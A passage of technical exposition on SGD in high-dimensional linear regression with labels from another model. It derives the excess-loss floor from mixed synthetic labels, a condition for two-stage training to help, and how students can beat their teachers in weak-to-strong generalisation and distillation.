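Suppose every input is fresh, but a share p of the labels, chosen at random, comes from another model with weights w* + δ. With d = w − w* as before, the student's error is d·x minus noise on a real example and (d − δ)·x minus noise on a synthetic one. Averaging the update gives

⟨d⟩ ← ⟨d⟩ − ηΣ(⟨d⟩ − pδ).

The average displacement therefore settles at ⟨d⟩ = pδ, whatever the stable learning rate, and leaves an excess loss of at least

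p² δᵀΣδ.

If the other model's excess loss δᵀΣδ is 0.5, a 10 per cent share of synthetic labels leaves an excess loss of 0.005, and a 50 per cent share leaves 0.125. More data with the same mixture cannot lower either value.

The disagreement between the two sources also acts as label noise of variance p(1 − p)δᵀΣδ. For 100 uncorrelated inputs, otherwise noiseless labels, p = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this noise adds 0.0024 to the floor of 0.005. Lowering η shrinks the added error but not the floor. To detect the floor, one can average x(w·x − y) over held-out real examples and many late training steps. The average is close to pΣδ if synthetic labels have displaced the student, and close to zero if only gradient noise remains.

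In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) prove upper and lower bounds that include this floor for a decaying learning rate, and find that averaging the weights over time does not remove the floor. Larger models can have a higher floor because they can represent more of δ. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, the excess loss after 50,000 examples rose roughly in proportion to p².

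### Synthetic labels first, real labels second

The floor disappears if the student trains on all the synthetic examples first and then only on real ones. In the second stage, each real example multiplies the average displacement along u_k by 1 − ηλ_k, so the effect of δ fades faster along directions with larger λ_k.

Li and Zou also derive the exact condition for the synthetic stage to help, given the same real examples and learning rates afterwards. For Gaussian inputs, it takes a simple form in the notation used here. Let c be the list of mean squared weight errors at the end of the synthetic stage. A student without that stage starts from the task powers v². After t real examples, the synthetic stage has helped if and only if

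λᵀAᵗc < λᵀAᵗv².

The label noise in the real stage adds the same amount to both losses, so it cancels. The table applies the condition to the earlier example with λ = (1, 0.1), v² = (1, 1) and η = 0.3.

| Squared errors when real training starts | Loss at that point | Loss after 10 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no synthetic stage | 1.10 | 0.094 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.05 | 0.078 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.65 | 0.120 |

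The synthetic stage in the second row nearly doubles the loss but still helps, because it improves the weak direction that ten real examples cannot correct. The stage in the third row gives a lower loss at first but a higher one in the end. The loss at the end of synthetic training therefore does not reliably show how useful that training is.

More synthetic examples reduce the error from label noise but not the error from the displacement. For one input that is always +1 or −1 and a synthetic learning rate of 1/s at step s, training on n synthetic examples helps exactly when δ² + σ₂²/n is below the initial squared error, where δ is the displacement and σ₂² is the variance of the synthetic label noise. If the initial squared error and σ₂² are both 1, training with a displacement of 0.95 helps only with at least 11 examples, and training with a displacement of 1 or more never helps.

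Li and Zou saw the same qualitative contrast between mixing and two-stage training in an image classifier and a language model. Their theory assumes that real and synthetic examples have the same input distribution, so it covers a model that labels real inputs, but not one that also generates the inputs.

### When a student beats its teacher

A student trained only on another model's labels (p = 1) converges to that model's weights, but it can outperform the model if training stops early. Starting from zero with a small learning rate, the student has copied a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλ_k n) of the other model's weight along u_k after n examples. It therefore copies the weights along directions with large λ_k first, including their errors, and early in training it has copied little of the error along directions with small λ_k.

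Suppose ten inputs have variance 1 and 990 have variance 0.1. The true target uses only the first ten, and the starting loss is 1. The labelling model has a random squared error of 0.001 in every weight, so its excess loss is 0.109. The student's expected excess loss is 0.018 at ηn = 3, rises to 0.084 by ηn = 20, and then approaches 0.109.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this filtering to explain *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong student outperforms the weaker teacher that labels its data. They train both models by one-pass SGD and prove that the student can outperform the teacher if both models can represent the target and the target lies in a few strong directions. If the target extends into the weak directions, stopping early discards signal along with noise.

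The labels cause no lasting bias when the labelling model captures every part of the target that the student could represent. Otherwise, the student learns to leave out the missing part, and more labels from the same model cannot restore it.

In *distillation*, a stronger model usually labels data for a weaker one. Wu and colleagues find that the weaker student gains most when its eigenvalues fall faster than the stronger model's. Suppose the student's fall as k^(−2.5) and the stronger model's as k^(−1.5), and the target's weights have equal average size in all the stronger model's directions. With unlimited labelled inputs, the advantage over direct training grows at least as roughly the 0.13 power of the number of real examples, up to logarithmic factors. This lower bound rises by a factor of only about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in real data.

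In a simulation with 100-dimensional inputs, the stronger model trained on 2,000 real examples and then labelled 500,000 new inputs. The student trained on these labels had an excess loss close to the stronger model's and lower than that of a student trained directly on the 2,000 examples. In experiments on estimating age from photographs, distillation also improved every student tested. The distilled student in the simulation saw 250 times as many inputs as the directly trained one, so the gain depends on having plenty of unlabelled data and enough computation to train on it.
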